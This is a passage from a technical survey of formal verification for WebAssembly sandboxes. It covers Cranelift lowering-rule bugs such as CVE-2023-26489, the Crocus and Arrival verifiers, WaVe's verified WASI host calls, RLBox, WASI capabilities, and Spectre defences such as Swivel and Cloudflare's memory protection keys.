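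Many rules are less direct, because CLIF and the processor do not offer the same operations. For example, CLIF can rotate an 8-bit value, but ARM64 processors rotate only 32-bit and 64-bit values. Rotating the 8-bit value 00000001 right by one place should give 10000000. If the compiler puts the value in a 64-bit register and rotates the whole register, the 1 moves to the top bit and the lowest eight bits become zero. Cranelift therefore needs separate rules for narrow values. Other rules combine several CLIF operations into one fast instruction, and one such rule caused a serious vulnerability.

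### CVE-2023-26489

An x86-64 instruction that accesses memory can shift part of the address left by up to three bits. A three-bit left shift multiplies a number by eight, which helps to find an entry in an array of 8-byte items. Cranelift had a rule that used this feature when a Wasm program shifted an index x before a read or write.

Wasm shifts the index as a 32-bit number, so any bits that move past the top are lost. Only then should the compiled code extend the result to 64 bits and add the base. Cranelift's rule extended the index first and shifted it afterwards:

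```
intended    base + zext(x << 3)
emitted     base + (zext(x) << 3)
```

Here zext means zero-extension, and << 3 means a left shift by three bits. If x is 2^30, the two versions give very different offsets:

```
intended    2^33 mod 2^32 = 0
emitted     2^33          = 8 GiB
```

The program should have accessed the first byte of its memory, but the compiled code accessed an address 8 GiB past it. By default, Wasmtime protected only the first 6 GiB from the start of each memory. The guard region in front of the memory didn't help because the wrong addresses were after the memory.

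The largest possible index and constant offset reached about 34 GiB past the base, according to OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. A hostile program could read or write memory in that range, which could belong to the host or to another customer's module. The entry rates the bug's severity at 9.9 out of 10. If a stray access hit an unmapped address, the program stopped with what looked like an ordinary trap, so hosts could not reliably tell whether anyone had exploited the bug.

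The developers fixed the bug by deleting the faulty rules. Cranelift then did the shift in a separate 32-bit instruction, which discards the extra bits. They also tried to update VeriWasm to check the current compiler's output, but decided it would take too much work.

### How Crocus checks a rule

*Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) presents Crocus, a tool built to catch such mistakes in the rules themselves. ISLE describes how to replace one expression with another but not what either computes, so Crocus needs an annotation for each term in a rule. The annotation for `iadd`, for instance, defines its result as the sum of its operands, x and y, in fixed-width binary arithmetic. An annotation can also include conditions, such as a shift amount of at most 3.

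From the annotations, Crocus builds a formula for the following claim:

> For every input that meets the conditions on the rule's left side, both sides give the same result, and the conditions on the right side hold.

Crocus then uses an SMT solver to search for an input that makes the claim false. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is correct for all inputs, provided the annotations are accurate. If the solver finds one, the developer gets it as a counterexample. Crocus repeats this for each width the rule can apply to, because a rule may be right for 64-bit values and wrong for 8-bit ones.

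If the annotations contradict each other, no input can meet all the conditions, so there is no counterexample to find and even a nonsensical rule would pass. To prevent this, Crocus first checks that at least one input meets them all.

For the rule behind CVE-2023-26489, the solver found a counterexample in under a second. It set the base to zero, the index to 0xD0000920, the shift to 2 and the constant offset to 0x30C04100:

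```
left side (CLIF)         0x070C06580
right side (x86-64)      0x370C06580
```

The two addresses are 12 GiB apart.

### What Crocus covered and found

VanHattum and colleagues used Crocus to check the ARM64 rules for all the integer operations in Wasm 1.0. They chose integers because Wasm programs use them to compute addresses, and ARM64 because developers had tested it less than x86-64. The 98 rules needed 136 annotations, about 1,000 lines in all. Crocus verified 86 of the rules at every width that applied, and another seven at some widths. Most of the unverified cases involved multiplication, division or remainders, which are hard for solvers at larger widths.

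These rules are a small part of the compiler. Cranelift used 253 different rules to compile the official Wasm 1.0 test suite, and Crocus had verified 50 of them, or 19.8%.

Crocus also reproduced three known bugs. One was CVE-2023-26489, for which the group annotated part of the x86-64 back end (the part of the compiler specific to that processor). Another was a 2022 vulnerability in division by a constant on ARM64. The group noticed this problem while writing the annotation, because the term that loaded the constant did not specify whether to sign-extend or zero-extend it.

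The third bug was in a rule that counts how many consecutive bits after the top bit are equal to it. For the 8-bit value 11111100, the answer is 5. The rule extended the value to 32 bits, did the count, and subtracted 24 for the added bits. But it filled the added bits with zeros instead of copies of the top bit, so the count was 23 and the result was −1.

The group also found two new bugs. The first was closely related to CVE-2023-26489, in a rule that Cranelift's developers had missed when they reviewed the addressing rules after that vulnerability. No existing program that used Cranelift could trigger it, but nothing in the compiler guaranteed this, so the developers fixed it. The second was a mistake in the conditions of three optimisation rules. For values narrower than 64 bits, the only constant these rules matched was zero, so they almost never applied. The compiled code was correct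 but slower than it should have been. Crocus found this bug with an optional check that more than one input meets a rule's conditions.

### The division bug that Crocus missed

When VanHattum and colleagues published Crocus, they knew of no bug found by other means in a rule Crocus had verified. The following year, several of them helped build a successor, Arrival, which found such a bug. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains it in detail.

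It concerns signed division of narrow integers. An 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127, so −128 divided by −1 gives 128, which doesn't fit. CLIF requires the program to trap in this case. The ARM64 rule first compared the divisor with −1. If they matched, it subtracted 1 from the other number and tested for overflow, since −128 is the only 8-bit value for which this subtraction overflows. But the rule did the subtraction in 32 bits:

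```
8-bit      −128 − 1 overflows      the program traps
32-bit     −128 − 1 = −129         no overflow, so no trap
```

The program then continued with a wrong result. Wasm has no 8-bit or 16-bit integer types, so the bug did not threaten its sandbox, but it could affect other compilers that use Cranelift.

Crocus had missed the bug partly because its annotations could describe only the value an operation returns, not a trap. The division rule also passed the overflow test to a helper term with its own rule. VanHattum and colleagues had annotated the helper by hand, and Crocus used that annotation without verifying the helper's rule.

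### Chaining rules together

Arrival avoids this problem by substituting rules into one another. If a division rule uses a helper, Arrival replaces the helper with the body of the helper's rule, and repeats this until only machine instructions remain. It then compares the original CLIF operation with the whole sequence. In the division example, it combined 12 rules into nine machine instructions and found the bug in under nine seconds.

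Chaining also means that most helpers need no annotation, but the number of combinations makes it difficult. A term with five rules creates five versions of everything that uses it, and when several such terms are used together, their numbers of versions multiply. McLoughlin and colleagues calculated that the ARM64 rules would produce over 487 million combinations, even without the rules that can apply to their own output any number of times.

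Arrival reduces the number of paths it must verify by keeping annotations on a few heavily used terms and stopping substitution there. It uses the annotation to verify the paths leading to such a term, and separately verifies that the term's own rules match the annotation. Most terms add few paths, since 94% of those in the ARM64 back end have four rules or fewer.

Whether a rule is correct can also depend on which rules take priority over it. For example, one rule chooses a 32-bit operation for values of up to 32 bits, and a lower-priority rule chooses a 64-bit operation for values of up to 64 bits. The second rule would be wrong for a 16-bit value, but Cranelift never uses it there because the first rule applies. A developer can set Arrival to account for these priorities. Otherwise, Arrival checks cases that can't happen and may report a false error, but it won't accept a faulty rule as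 a result.

### A small model of memory

To verify reads and writes, Arrival also has to describe their effects on memory. A full model would treat memory as a huge array of bytes, which slows solvers down. McLoughlin and colleagues noticed that a single lowering usually involves at most one read or write. They therefore record only three things about a read, once for the CLIF code and once for the machine code:

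- whether it happens
- its address
- how many bits it reads

The two records must match. Arrival represents the value in memory as a single unknown that both sides share, so it can still detect a mistake such as sign-extending a value that should be zero-extended. It handles writes in much the same way, and a true-or-false variable on each side indicates whether the program traps.

Arrival catches the kind of error that matters most for the sandbox, because a lowering that computes the wrong address fails the comparison. But it doesn't check whether the address is inside the sandbox. If Wasmtime left out a bounds check when it generated the CLIF code, the machine code would reproduce the unsafe access and Arrival would accept it.

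### Instruction meanings from Arm

A mistake in a handwritten machine model can undermine a proof, as happened when VeriWasm missed CVE-2021-32629. Arrival takes most of its instruction meanings from Arm's machine-readable specification. That specification describes the whole processor, including many details that don't matter to a compiler, and it gives the meaning of one fully specified instruction at a time.

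Cranelift's rules deal with whole families of instructions. One family, which does arithmetic on a register and a 12-bit constant, contains 67,108,864 instructions if every combination of operation, registers and constant is counted. McLoughlin and colleagues treat the constant as an unknown and use one representative register for each position, since nearly all registers behave alike. This leaves 16 templates, and a tool derives a short formula for each from Arm's specification.

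The templates could be wrong, so Arrival fills in every possible value of the unknown parts and compares the resulting bytes with the output of Cranelift's assembler. The comparison quickly exposed a constant that the researchers had put in the wrong position. It also checks part of the compiler's final stage, because the assembler must produce the instruction that the formula describes.

Cranelift groups its ARM64 instructions into families, and the verified rules use 42 of them. Arrival derived the meanings of 39 families (93%) automatically, and the researchers wrote the other three by hand. Two of those three use an unusually complicated encoding for constants. The third consists of Cranelift's internal pseudo-instructions, including the one for traps, which Arm's specification doesn't cover.

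### What the 10,807 proofs cover

McLoughlin and colleagues applied Arrival to the ARM64 rules for Wasm 1.0's arithmetic and memory operations. They counted each chain of rules separately for each combination of value widths, and refer to the results as paths:

| Type of operation | Possible paths | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10,368 | 10,368 | 0 |
| Floating point | 66 | 66 | 0 |
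| Integer and other | 400 | 373 | 27 |
| **Total** | **10,834** | **10,807** | **27** |

About 96% of the proved paths are memory accesses, so the number of proved paths is a poor measure of how much of the compiler Arrival covers. Mistakes in memory accesses would, however, be the most dangerous. The solvers ran out of time after four hours on the 27 unproved paths, which involve division, remainders and counting bits, but found no counterexamples.

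A quicker run limited the solver to one minute per path and finished within 11 minutes on a desktop computer. McLoughlin and colleagues report that it verified 97.8% of the paths in scope. Their detailed figures show only 55 timeouts, or 0.5% of the possible paths. The 97.8% seems to be based on a total that includes 182 combinations that can never occur, which would explain why it is lower than the timeout count implies.

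The proofs still depend on handwritten definitions. CLIF has no official formal semantics, so the researchers wrote definitions for 60 of its terms, copying from the Wasm standard where they could. They also described 84 terms that call Rust code outside ISLE. A mistake in any of these definitions could hide a compiler bug, as the wrong helper annotation did in Crocus.

### The rest of the compiler

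Most of Cranelift's pipeline is still outside these proofs:

| Part of the compiler | Verification |
|---|---|
| Translation to CLIF, including sandbox checks | No published proof |
| Optimiser | Work on some rules in progress |
| ARM64 lowering | Arithmetic and ordinary memory access in Wasm 1.0, with few exceptions |
| x86-64 lowering | A few rules, in Crocus |
| Register allocation | A checker that developers run during fuzzing |
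| Encoding as bytes | Partly checked for the ARM64 instructions that Arrival covers |

The optimiser is unproved, and it may also leave gaps in what the lowering proofs cover. McLoughlin and colleagues chose which lowering rules to verify by listing the CLIF operations that Wasmtime generates from Wasm. The optimiser can introduce other operations, whose lowering rules may not have been verified.

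Many of the optimiser's rewrite rules are also written in ISLE, so the same method can apply to them. VanHattum and colleagues used it to check a rule that had passed code review but broke a test. The rule simplified "(x AND y) OR z" to "x OR z", which is valid only when z is the inverse of y. The rule checked for this, but ISLE treated "false" as a successful match, so the compiler applied the rule to any constants y and z. Crocus produced a counterexample after less than two hours of work to extend it. Souper, another tool based on an SMT solver, had derived the simplification correctly, but a developer introduced the mistake when translating it into ISLE.

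VanHattum confirmed in a discussion among Cranelift's developers (Jang, 2026, *The new rule verifier*) that Arrival could now handle optimiser rules, although the work on floating-point arithmetic was unfinished. New bugs were still appearing in optimiser rules. In April 2026, myunbin (2026, *wasmtime / PR #13031*) traced one to a rule that removed width conversions around additions and subtractions without checking the original widths. The rule could produce an operation on a 16-bit value where CLIF required 32 bits.

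The register allocator has a checker that compares the code before and after allocation. The lowering proofs assume that the allocator preserves whatever a register holds. CVE-2021-32629 violated that assumption. Verifying each rule separately cannot rule out bugs like this one, which arise from the interaction between two stages.

Arrival's published results also leave out the ARM64 lowering rules for vector (SIMD) instructions, atomic memory operations and control flow. *Control flow specs in Arrival* (Stanisic, May 2026) reported that jumps, conditional branches and calls still had no specifications. The bounds check on a call through a table depends on some of these instructions.

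The largest gap in Arrival's proofs is x86-64. McLoughlin and colleagues chose ARM64 partly because Arm publishes a machine-readable specification, while Intel had not yet released the one it had promised. The sail-x86 model described earlier might help fill this gap. CVE-2023-26489 was an x86-64 bug, so Arrival's proofs would not have covered the rule that caused it.

### Is Cranelift "formally verified"?

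Wasmtime's developers are inconsistent about how much of the Cranelift code generator has been verified. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind the project, lists among its security practices that Cranelift "has been formally verified", but later applies the phrase only to the lowering rules. Cranelift's website refers more carefully to work with academic groups to "formally verify parts of the compiler".

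The website's wording fits the evidence. Researchers have verified most of the ARM64 rules that translate Wasm 1.0's arithmetic and memory accesses, a substantial result for a compiler in everyday use. But the Bytecode Alliance says x86-64 has historically been the back end most used in production. A host running Wasmtime on an x86-64 server benefits from Crocus having found bugs, but no theorem covers the code its compiler produces.

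Wasmtime could still have vulnerabilities even if every rule were verified. When VanHattum and colleagues submitted their paper, the project had published 14 vulnerabilities, 10 of which did not involve ISLE.

Verification also applies only to the version of the rules that was checked. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime / PR #9178 ISLE* (2024), developers added Crocus to Wasmtime's repository in October 2024 but left its tests out of the automatic checks that run on every change. Arrival was still separate in January 2026, when VanHattum hoped to add it that spring. Developers kept changing the rules in the meantime. One ARM64 rule that had changed since the researchers last updated their model caused a sandbox escape, which came to light in April 2026. The Bytecode Alliance then promised to speed up adding verification to Wasmtime so that the automatic checks would cover every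 change to a lowering rule.

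## Do the proofs cover the calls from the sandbox to its host?

Even a perfect compiler confines only the code inside the sandbox. That code cannot open a file or send a network message directly, so it makes a host call, and the runtime performs the operation with the host's permissions. The operating system treats the request like any other from the host process because it has no record of the sandboxes inside.

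Host calls can put the host's memory at risk as well as its files. When a sandboxed program reads a file, the runtime gives the kernel an address for storing the data. The kernel will write to any writable address in the process, including addresses that hold the host's data. If the runtime passes the wrong address, the kernel can write outside the sandbox, and no check in the compiled code can stop it. The theorems about RockSalt, VeriWasm and vWasm all leave the runtime in the trusted computing base (TCB).

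### Two faults in real runtimes

Native Client's runtime let sandboxed programs copy data into a block of shared memory. The program supplied an offset and a length, and the runtime refused the request if their sum was larger than the block. The flaw was that the sum could overflow. Suppose the block has 65,536 bytes and the runtime adds 32-bit numbers:

```
offset               4,294,967,280
length                          32
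true sum             4,294,967,312
sum in 32 bits                  16
```

Since 16 is less than 65,536, the request passes, and the copy goes outside the block. An attacker could use this to reach memory belonging to the runtime or to other sandboxes. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes this bug and reports similar overflows in two Wasm runtimes, WAMR and Wasmer.

Wasmer also had a fault that involved no memory error. Its implementation of `path_remove_directory`, the WASI host call that deletes a directory, copied the path from the sandbox, checked that it lay within the directory allotted to the program, and produced a safe version of it. But it then passed the original path to the operating system, so a sandboxed program could delete directories elsewhere on the host. Eight other host calls in Wasmer did the same check and used the result correctly.

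### How WaVe describes a safe host call

WaVe is a runtime built to rule out both kinds of fault. It implements 45 WASI host calls for Linux and macOS in Rust. Its developers, several of whom also worked on VeriWasm, verified the code with Prusti, a tool for automatically proving that Rust functions meet conditions written by the programmer.

The proof records only *effects*, which are actions that could break the sandbox, such as writing to a range of memory, accessing a path or connecting to a network address. It does not model files or the kernel's internal tables. WaVe has seven kinds of effect, and a description of the operating system lists the effects each system call can have. For `read`, it lists one memory write, with the address and length that the runtime passed to the kernel.

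A separate safety policy defines which effects are acceptable. For a memory access, it requires:

```
pointer ≥ base
pointer + length < base + size
base ≤ base + size
pointer ≤ pointer + length
```

The first two lines keep the access inside linear memory, and the last two rule out overflow. Native Client's check had no equivalent of the last line.

Prusti adds each possible effect to a list that exists only during verification. The theorem is that if every effect on the list is safe before a host call, every effect is still safe afterwards, whatever arguments the sandboxed program supplies. The list starts empty, so by induction the policy holds for any sequence of host calls.

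The WaVe project has 7,264 lines, of which 5,907 are runtime code and proof that Prusti checks. The other 1,357 are in the TCB, so a reviewer must trust them. They include 43 lines for the policy, 567 that describe the operating system, and 548 that extend Prusti with features WaVe needed, such as operations on individual bits.

### One host call, step by step

WaVe's version of `path_remove_directory` works as follows:

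1. The sandboxed program supplies an index and a length that locate the path's text in linear memory. WaVe checks that the text lies inside that memory and that adding the two numbers does not overflow.
2. WaVe copies the text into the runtime's own memory. Prusti has to prove that the source is inside linear memory and that the destination has enough room. Without the check in step 1, this proof would fail.
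3. A function called `translate_path` turns the text into a path relative to the sandbox's root directory. The developers declared that its result always lies within that directory, and Prusti proves that it does.
4. WaVe passes the new path to `unlinkat`, the system call that removes the directory. The policy allows this only for paths inside the root directory, which step 3 guarantees. If the code used the original path, as Wasmer did, Prusti would reject it.
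5. WaVe converts the operating system's error code into WASI's and returns it.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A path can climb out of a directory with `..`, so the policy tracks the path's depth, adding one for each directory the path enters and subtracting one for each `..`. The depth must stay at or above zero throughout the path, not just at the end, because `../foo` ends at depth 0 but lies outside the root.

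Symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location, can also lead outside the sandbox. For example, code in a sandbox with the root `/sbx` might request `/sbx/evil/data.json`, where `evil` is a link to `/secrets`. WaVe replaces each link with its target before checking the path's depth, and Prusti proves that the final path contains no links that the system call would follow. The proof doesn't show that WaVe replaced the links correctly, so a mistake there could open the wrong file, but only one inside the sandbox's directory.

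The policy also limits network connections to a list of addresses that the host chooses and the sandbox cannot change. The proof covers the creation of the sandbox too, showing that the runtime reserves 8 GiB and makes the second half inaccessible. Proofs about compiled code usually assume this.

### Testing and speed

A wrong description of a system call would undermine the proof, so Johnson and colleagues tested the descriptions against real systems. For calls that write to several buffers at once, they blocked access to nearly all other memory before each call, so that a write in an unexpected place would cause an error. In 24 hours of fuzzing, they found no mistakes in the descriptions, but they did find that WaVe failed to close a directory when it shut down a sandbox. A host that started many sandboxes could eventually run out of file handles, but the safety policy doesn't cover this.

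The group also ran random sequences of calls on WaVe, Wasmtime, Wasmer and WAMR and compared the results. They found no bugs in WaVe, but Wasmer let programs write to files they had opened only for reading.

Verification didn't make WaVe slow. In a test of the SQLite database with 811,000 host calls, those calls took 1.11 times as long as the operating system's share of the work, compared with 1.59 times for Wasmtime. WaVe was slower than Wasmtime at opening files, because its method of resolving paths is simpler and less optimised. Part of its advantage elsewhere may come from having fewer features, since Wasmtime's version had some support for asynchronous calls and the researchers couldn't isolate the time this added. WaVe's proof takes 30 to 60 minutes to rerun, according to its public repository, *WaVe*.

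### What WaVe assumes

WaVe's guarantee holds only if the code is already confined. Johnson and colleagues suggest combining WaVe with a checker such as VeriWasm to get an almost complete guarantee, but the two tools don't fit together directly. VeriWasm is built for code compiled by Lucet, while WaVe's benchmarks used wasm2c, which translates Wasm into C. WaVe also loads the compiled program with the operating system's ordinary library loader, which is complicated and hasn't been proved correct.

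Each sandbox may have only one thread, because a second thread could change data in linear memory after the runtime checked it but before the runtime used it.

A similar race can happen in the file system. WaVe resolves a path in several steps, so another process with the right permissions could replace a directory with a symbolic link after the check. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the sandbox's root directory.

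That directory must also contain no special files that would let a program reach outside the sandbox. On Linux, for example, `/proc/self/mem` gives a process access to its own memory as if it were a file. A sandboxed program that could write to it could overwrite the host's memory, even though the runtime would treat this as an ordinary write to a permitted file. The operating system must also match WaVe's description of it, which testing supports but cannot prove.

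### Registers and the stack at the crossing

Checking a host call's arguments is not enough, because the host and the sandboxed code use the same processor registers. *Isolation without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a font library in Firefox. Suppose the browser keeps the address of its screen buffer in register r12 and calls the library. By convention, a function that changes r12 must restore it before returning, but a hostile library can leave a different address there. The browser then copies the library's output to an address the attacker chose, even though the library itself never writes outside its sandbox.

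Registers can also leak information, such as an encryption key that the browser left in one. The usual protection is to save and clear the registers and switch to a separate stack at every crossing, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Mistakes in this code have let programs escape from Native Client, and a mistake in a Wasm system corrupted the host application's state.

Kolosick and colleagues showed that a plain function call is safe if the sandboxed code meets five conditions:

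- Every function restores the registers it is supposed to preserve.
- Every function returns to its caller.
- Every call passes the arguments that the called function expects.
- No function writes to another function's part of the stack.
- No function reads a register or stack location before giving it a value.

Wasm's rules already imply these conditions, but a compiler bug could break them, so VeriZero, the extension of VeriWasm mentioned earlier, checks them in the machine code. It labels each value as initialised, uninitialised, or the original content of a particular register. When a function returns, r12 must have the label "original content of r12". VeriZero also checks the types of functions called through a table, which VeriWasm left out.

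The soundness proof has to avoid a circular argument, since a function is safe only if the functions it calls are safe, and they may call it back. Kolosick and colleagues do this by counting steps, proving that every function behaves well for n steps if the others behave well for fewer. As with VeriWasm, the theorem is about a simplified assembly language, so it applies to x86-64 code only if the translation is accurate.

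Removing the extra work at each crossing made a large difference:

| | Lucet's original crossing | Optimised saving and clearing | Plain function call | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indirect call | 1,137 ns | 209 ns | 66 ns | 56 ns |
| Firefox font test | 8,173 ms | 2,246 ms | 2,032 ms | 1,116 ms |

The improvement allowed Mozilla to release Firefox with this font library in a sandbox.

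### Checking what comes back

A host can still harm itself by using a value from sandboxed code without checking it. When Firefox displays a JPEG image, it gets the length of each row from the image library and copies that many bytes into a buffer. If a compromised library returns a length greater than the buffer's size, Firefox will overwrite its own memory.

*RLBox*, by Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, describes a C++ framework that makes such mistakes harder to make. It gives every value from the sandbox the type `tainted`. If a programmer passes a tainted length to the copying function, the browser won't compile. The programmer must first call `copy_and_verify` and supply a test, such as checking that the length doesn't exceed the buffer's size. RLBox automatically checks that pointers point into the sandbox.

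RLBox added dozens to hundreds of automatic checks per library, and programmers wrote the remaining checks, which took only two to four lines each on average. By December 2021, Firefox was using RLBox for five libraries. But RLBox doesn't prove that the programmers' checks are correct. For example, a check that accepts every length would compile. Programmers can also skip a check with a function named `UNSAFE_unverified`, which lets them convert a large program gradually.

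### The confused deputy

A host call can work exactly as its developers intended and still give a program too much power. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file. When a user named the billing file for the output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to it, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

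Hosts for sandboxed code can make the same mistake. Suppose a company lets customers' plugins call a function that downloads web pages. The function runs inside the company's network, so a plugin could use it to download an internal administration page. Theorems about memory don't rule this out, because every memory access is within bounds and the function returns the page requested. WaVe's network policy would prevent it only if the host had left the internal address off its list of allowed addresses, and WaVe's proof covers WASI calls, not functions that a company adds. Tools that a host gives to an AI agent carry the same risk.

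Permission to print text can let sandboxed code affect the host. According to Wasmtime's security documentation, some terminals respond to special character sequences by writing files, running commands or inserting text as if the user had typed it. Wasmtime therefore makes these sequences harmless before printing output from sandboxed code to a terminal.

### What WASI's capabilities add

WASI tries to prevent confused deputies through capabilities. A capability is a reference to a resource that also serves as permission to use it. According to WASI's design principles, a program cannot forge a capability and can get one only from someone who passes it on. In Hardy's example, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

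WASI has changed how it grants access between versions. A WASI 0.1 program starts with a set of open directories chosen by the host. In WASI 0.2, released in February 2024, a program lists the kinds of access it needs as separate imports, which a host can inspect before running it. The program must also pass a network capability to each call that opens a connection. WASI 0.3, released on 11 June 2026, removed this requirement and grants network access to the component as a whole. This is more convenient, but one part of a component can no longer deny another part network access by withholding the capability. A host can still filter the component's network access, for example to allow only certain addresses.

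WASI's security documentation calls this model stronger than the usual isolation between processes, because a program starts with no access. That is a fair point about defaults, but the runtime has to enforce them. Wasmer's directory bug allowed access beyond the one directory the host had granted. Capabilities also don't help if the host grants too much, since a program with permission to change a whole directory can delete everything in it.

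### The component model and newer versions of WASI

WASI 0.2 and 0.3 are built on the component model, a layer above core Wasm that defines how programs with separate memories exchange values such as strings and lists. No published proof appears to cover the component model or either of these versions of WASI. The component model also still lacks a complete formal definition, which such a proof would need. Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026) describes a "formally specified" version 1.0 as a goal.

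The design is also harder to verify than the interface WaVe implements. To return a list of strings, the runtime currently calls back into the receiving component to allocate memory for each string. Untrusted code therefore runs during the transfer, and a proof would have to show that it cannot invalidate an earlier check. The runtime also converts strings between encodings, and Wasmtime's conversion code had bugs in 2026.

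A planned change would simplify both steps. The runtime would return a numbered handle for each value, and the receiving component would choose where to put it. Some of the string conversion would move into the sandboxed code, where a mistake could do less damage.

WASI 0.3 also makes nearly all file operations asynchronous, so a program can continue while the host is still working on its request. WaVe's proof assumes that each call finishes before the program continues. A proof for 0.3 would have to show that a request remains safe while it is pending. The interface also keeps changing, and in August 2026 WASI adopted a new data type for version 0.3.1.

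Many production systems still use WASI 0.1, so WaVe's approach remains relevant to them. But WaVe's theorem covers only its own code, and Wasmtime's implementation of the same calls appears to have no comparable proof.

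## Can a proved sandbox still leak secrets or exhaust its host?

A sandboxed program can learn a secret without reading it directly. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the time a read takes depends on what other code has accessed. By timing reads, a program can sometimes work out another program's data through this side channel. A program can also harm the host without leaving its sandbox, for example by looping forever.

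The proofs about machine code in the previous sections don't rule out leaked secrets or an exhausted host. Their processor models have registers and memory but no cache or clock, and execute instructions strictly in program order. In the LFI proof, Sotoudeh and Yedidia counted a violation only when an access outside the sandbox succeeded, so a run that leaks a key through its timing counts as safe. Bosamiya and colleagues' vWasm paper calls protection against side channels and denial of service "orthogonal and out of scope".

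### How a processor runs past a check

A processor often reaches a branch before it has the data that determines which path to take. It predicts the path from past behaviour and keeps executing, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the right path, but any data it loaded on the wrong path stays in the cache. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, uses these traces to recover secrets.

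Suppose a program tries to read entry 500 of a ten-entry table. In the formal models, the bounds check fails and the load never happens. A real processor may predict that the check will pass, as it usually does, and load whatever lies at that position. It soon discards the value, but if it has already used the value to choose the address of another read, that second read affects the cache in a way that depends on the value, and an attacker may be able to infer the value from timing.

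A mask is safer than a bounds check here because it is ordinary arithmetic, and these processors don't predict its result. An access that follows its mask stays in the sandbox even on a mispredicted path. But processors also predict the targets of computed jumps and returns, and RockSalt's rules on where a program can jump don't restrict those predictions. A wrong prediction can make the processor skip the mask or run the host's own code.

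### The risk of sharing a process

*Swivel* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2021) divides these attacks into two main kinds. In a *breakout*, a malicious module speculatively reads memory outside its own sandbox. In a *poisoning* attack, it influences the processor's predictions so that another sandbox, or the host, leaks its own data.

Separate processes protect well against breakouts, because one process normally has no address for another's data. When sandboxes share a process, every customer's data has an address there, and only the inserted checks keep a module away from it. Chrome and Firefox therefore put different websites in separate processes. Poisoning is still possible, since processes can influence each other's predictions, and separate processes lose the fast startup and switching that make software sandboxes attractive.

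Cloudflare's Workers service runs customers' JavaScript and Wasm in V8. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that the service must host many thousands of programs, so they share processes. To make timing attacks harder, the service froze its clock during computation and moved suspicious programs into their own processes.

These defences were not enough. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, some of them at Cloudflare, stole a login token from their own test program on the production service. They extracted up to 12 bits per second with about 99% accuracy, compared with 2 bits per minute in earlier work. At those rates, a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds instead of more than two hours. They also concluded that a host can't deny an attacker a clock if it lets the attacker contact other machines. A Wasm host that withholds the clock but allows network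 access therefore has the same problem.

Cloudflare reports that it has already blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it in the last three years. Part of the solution was memory protection keys, a hardware feature of many x86-64 processors. These keys label regions of memory, and each thread can access only regions whose key it holds. Cloudflare can use about 12 keys, far fewer than it has customers. If it assigns them at random, a stray access will reach memory with a different key, and be blocked, about 11 times out of 12.

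Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes how the company raised this to 100% in one common scenario. Cloudflare uses V8's sandbox, which replaces most full addresses with offsets that reach only a limited range. It gives each sandbox within any 32 GiB stretch of memory a different key, so a stray access within that range hits memory protected by a different key. Schwarzl and colleagues consider hardware protection the most effective defence for a shared process. They warn that V8's sandbox alone does not remove every opportunity for Spectre attacks, and that an attacker who could already run arbitrary machine code might change which keys a thread holds.

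### Swivel's two designs

The simplest software defence is a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier results are known. Narayan and colleagues found that using fences to stop speculation in Wasm code made benchmarks 1.8 to 7.3 times slower. Their system, Swivel, allows speculation but tries to make wrong guesses harmless.

Swivel divides compiled code into *linear blocks*, which run straight through to a single jump, call or return. Each block masks its own memory accesses instead of relying on a check in an earlier block. A reserved register holds the start of linear memory, and the sandboxed code can't change it. Accesses to linear memory therefore stay inside the sandbox even if the processor mispredicts which block to run next. The compiler can't move a mask from one block to another, which is a common optimisation, and it must mask an index again after reloading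 it from the stack.

This works only if execution always enters a block at its start. Swivel has two ways to ensure that:

- **Swivel-SFI** works on existing x86-64 processors. It keeps return addresses on a separate stack, replaces return instructions with jumps, and clears the processor's record of jump destinations whenever execution enters or leaves a sandbox.
- **Swivel-CET** uses newer Intel features. The processor accepts a computed jump only if it lands on a special marker instruction, and it checks returns against a protected copy of the return addresses.

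Each design has a version with lower overhead, which makes poisoning harder by placing code at random addresses, and a stricter version that aims to eliminate it. Strict Swivel-SFI replaces every conditional branch with a computed jump, whose prediction record it can clear. Strict Swivel-CET stores the label of the intended block before each jump and compares it with the label of the block it reaches. If they differ, the code clears the registers that hold the starting addresses of memory and the stack, so later accesses go to unmapped addresses.

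The group compared both designs with ordinary Lucet on the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks that can run as Wasm:

| | Slowdown with random placement | Slowdown with strict protection |
|---|---|---|
| Swivel-SFI | At most 10.3% | 3.3% to 86.1%, average 47.3% |
| Swivel-CET | At most 6.1% | 8.0% to 240.2%, average 96.3% |

The strict hardware-assisted version is slower because it makes memory accesses wait for the label comparison. But it is the only one of the four that remains safe when two threads share a processor core, though it guards only against leaks through the data cache. All four versions assume that the compiler and runtime are correct, so Swivel would complement, not replace, a proof of ordinary sandboxing.

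### What Wasmtime does by default

Wasmtime's protection is much more limited. The Bytecode Alliance lists Spectre mitigations among the project's security practices, but Wasmtime's own documentation calls them "basic". They cover three places where compiled code checks a number before using it:

- the index for a call through a function table
- the index for a jump table
- the index for linear memory, when the runtime uses explicit bounds checks

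In the Bytecode Alliance's *PR #4092* (2022), Fallin explains the method already in use for memory and extends it to tables. After the usual comparison, the code runs a conditional move, an instruction that selects one of two values without a branch. It selects the real address if the index is valid and a harmless one, such as zero, if not. The processor may mispredict the branch, but it has to wait for the result of the comparison before it can use either address.

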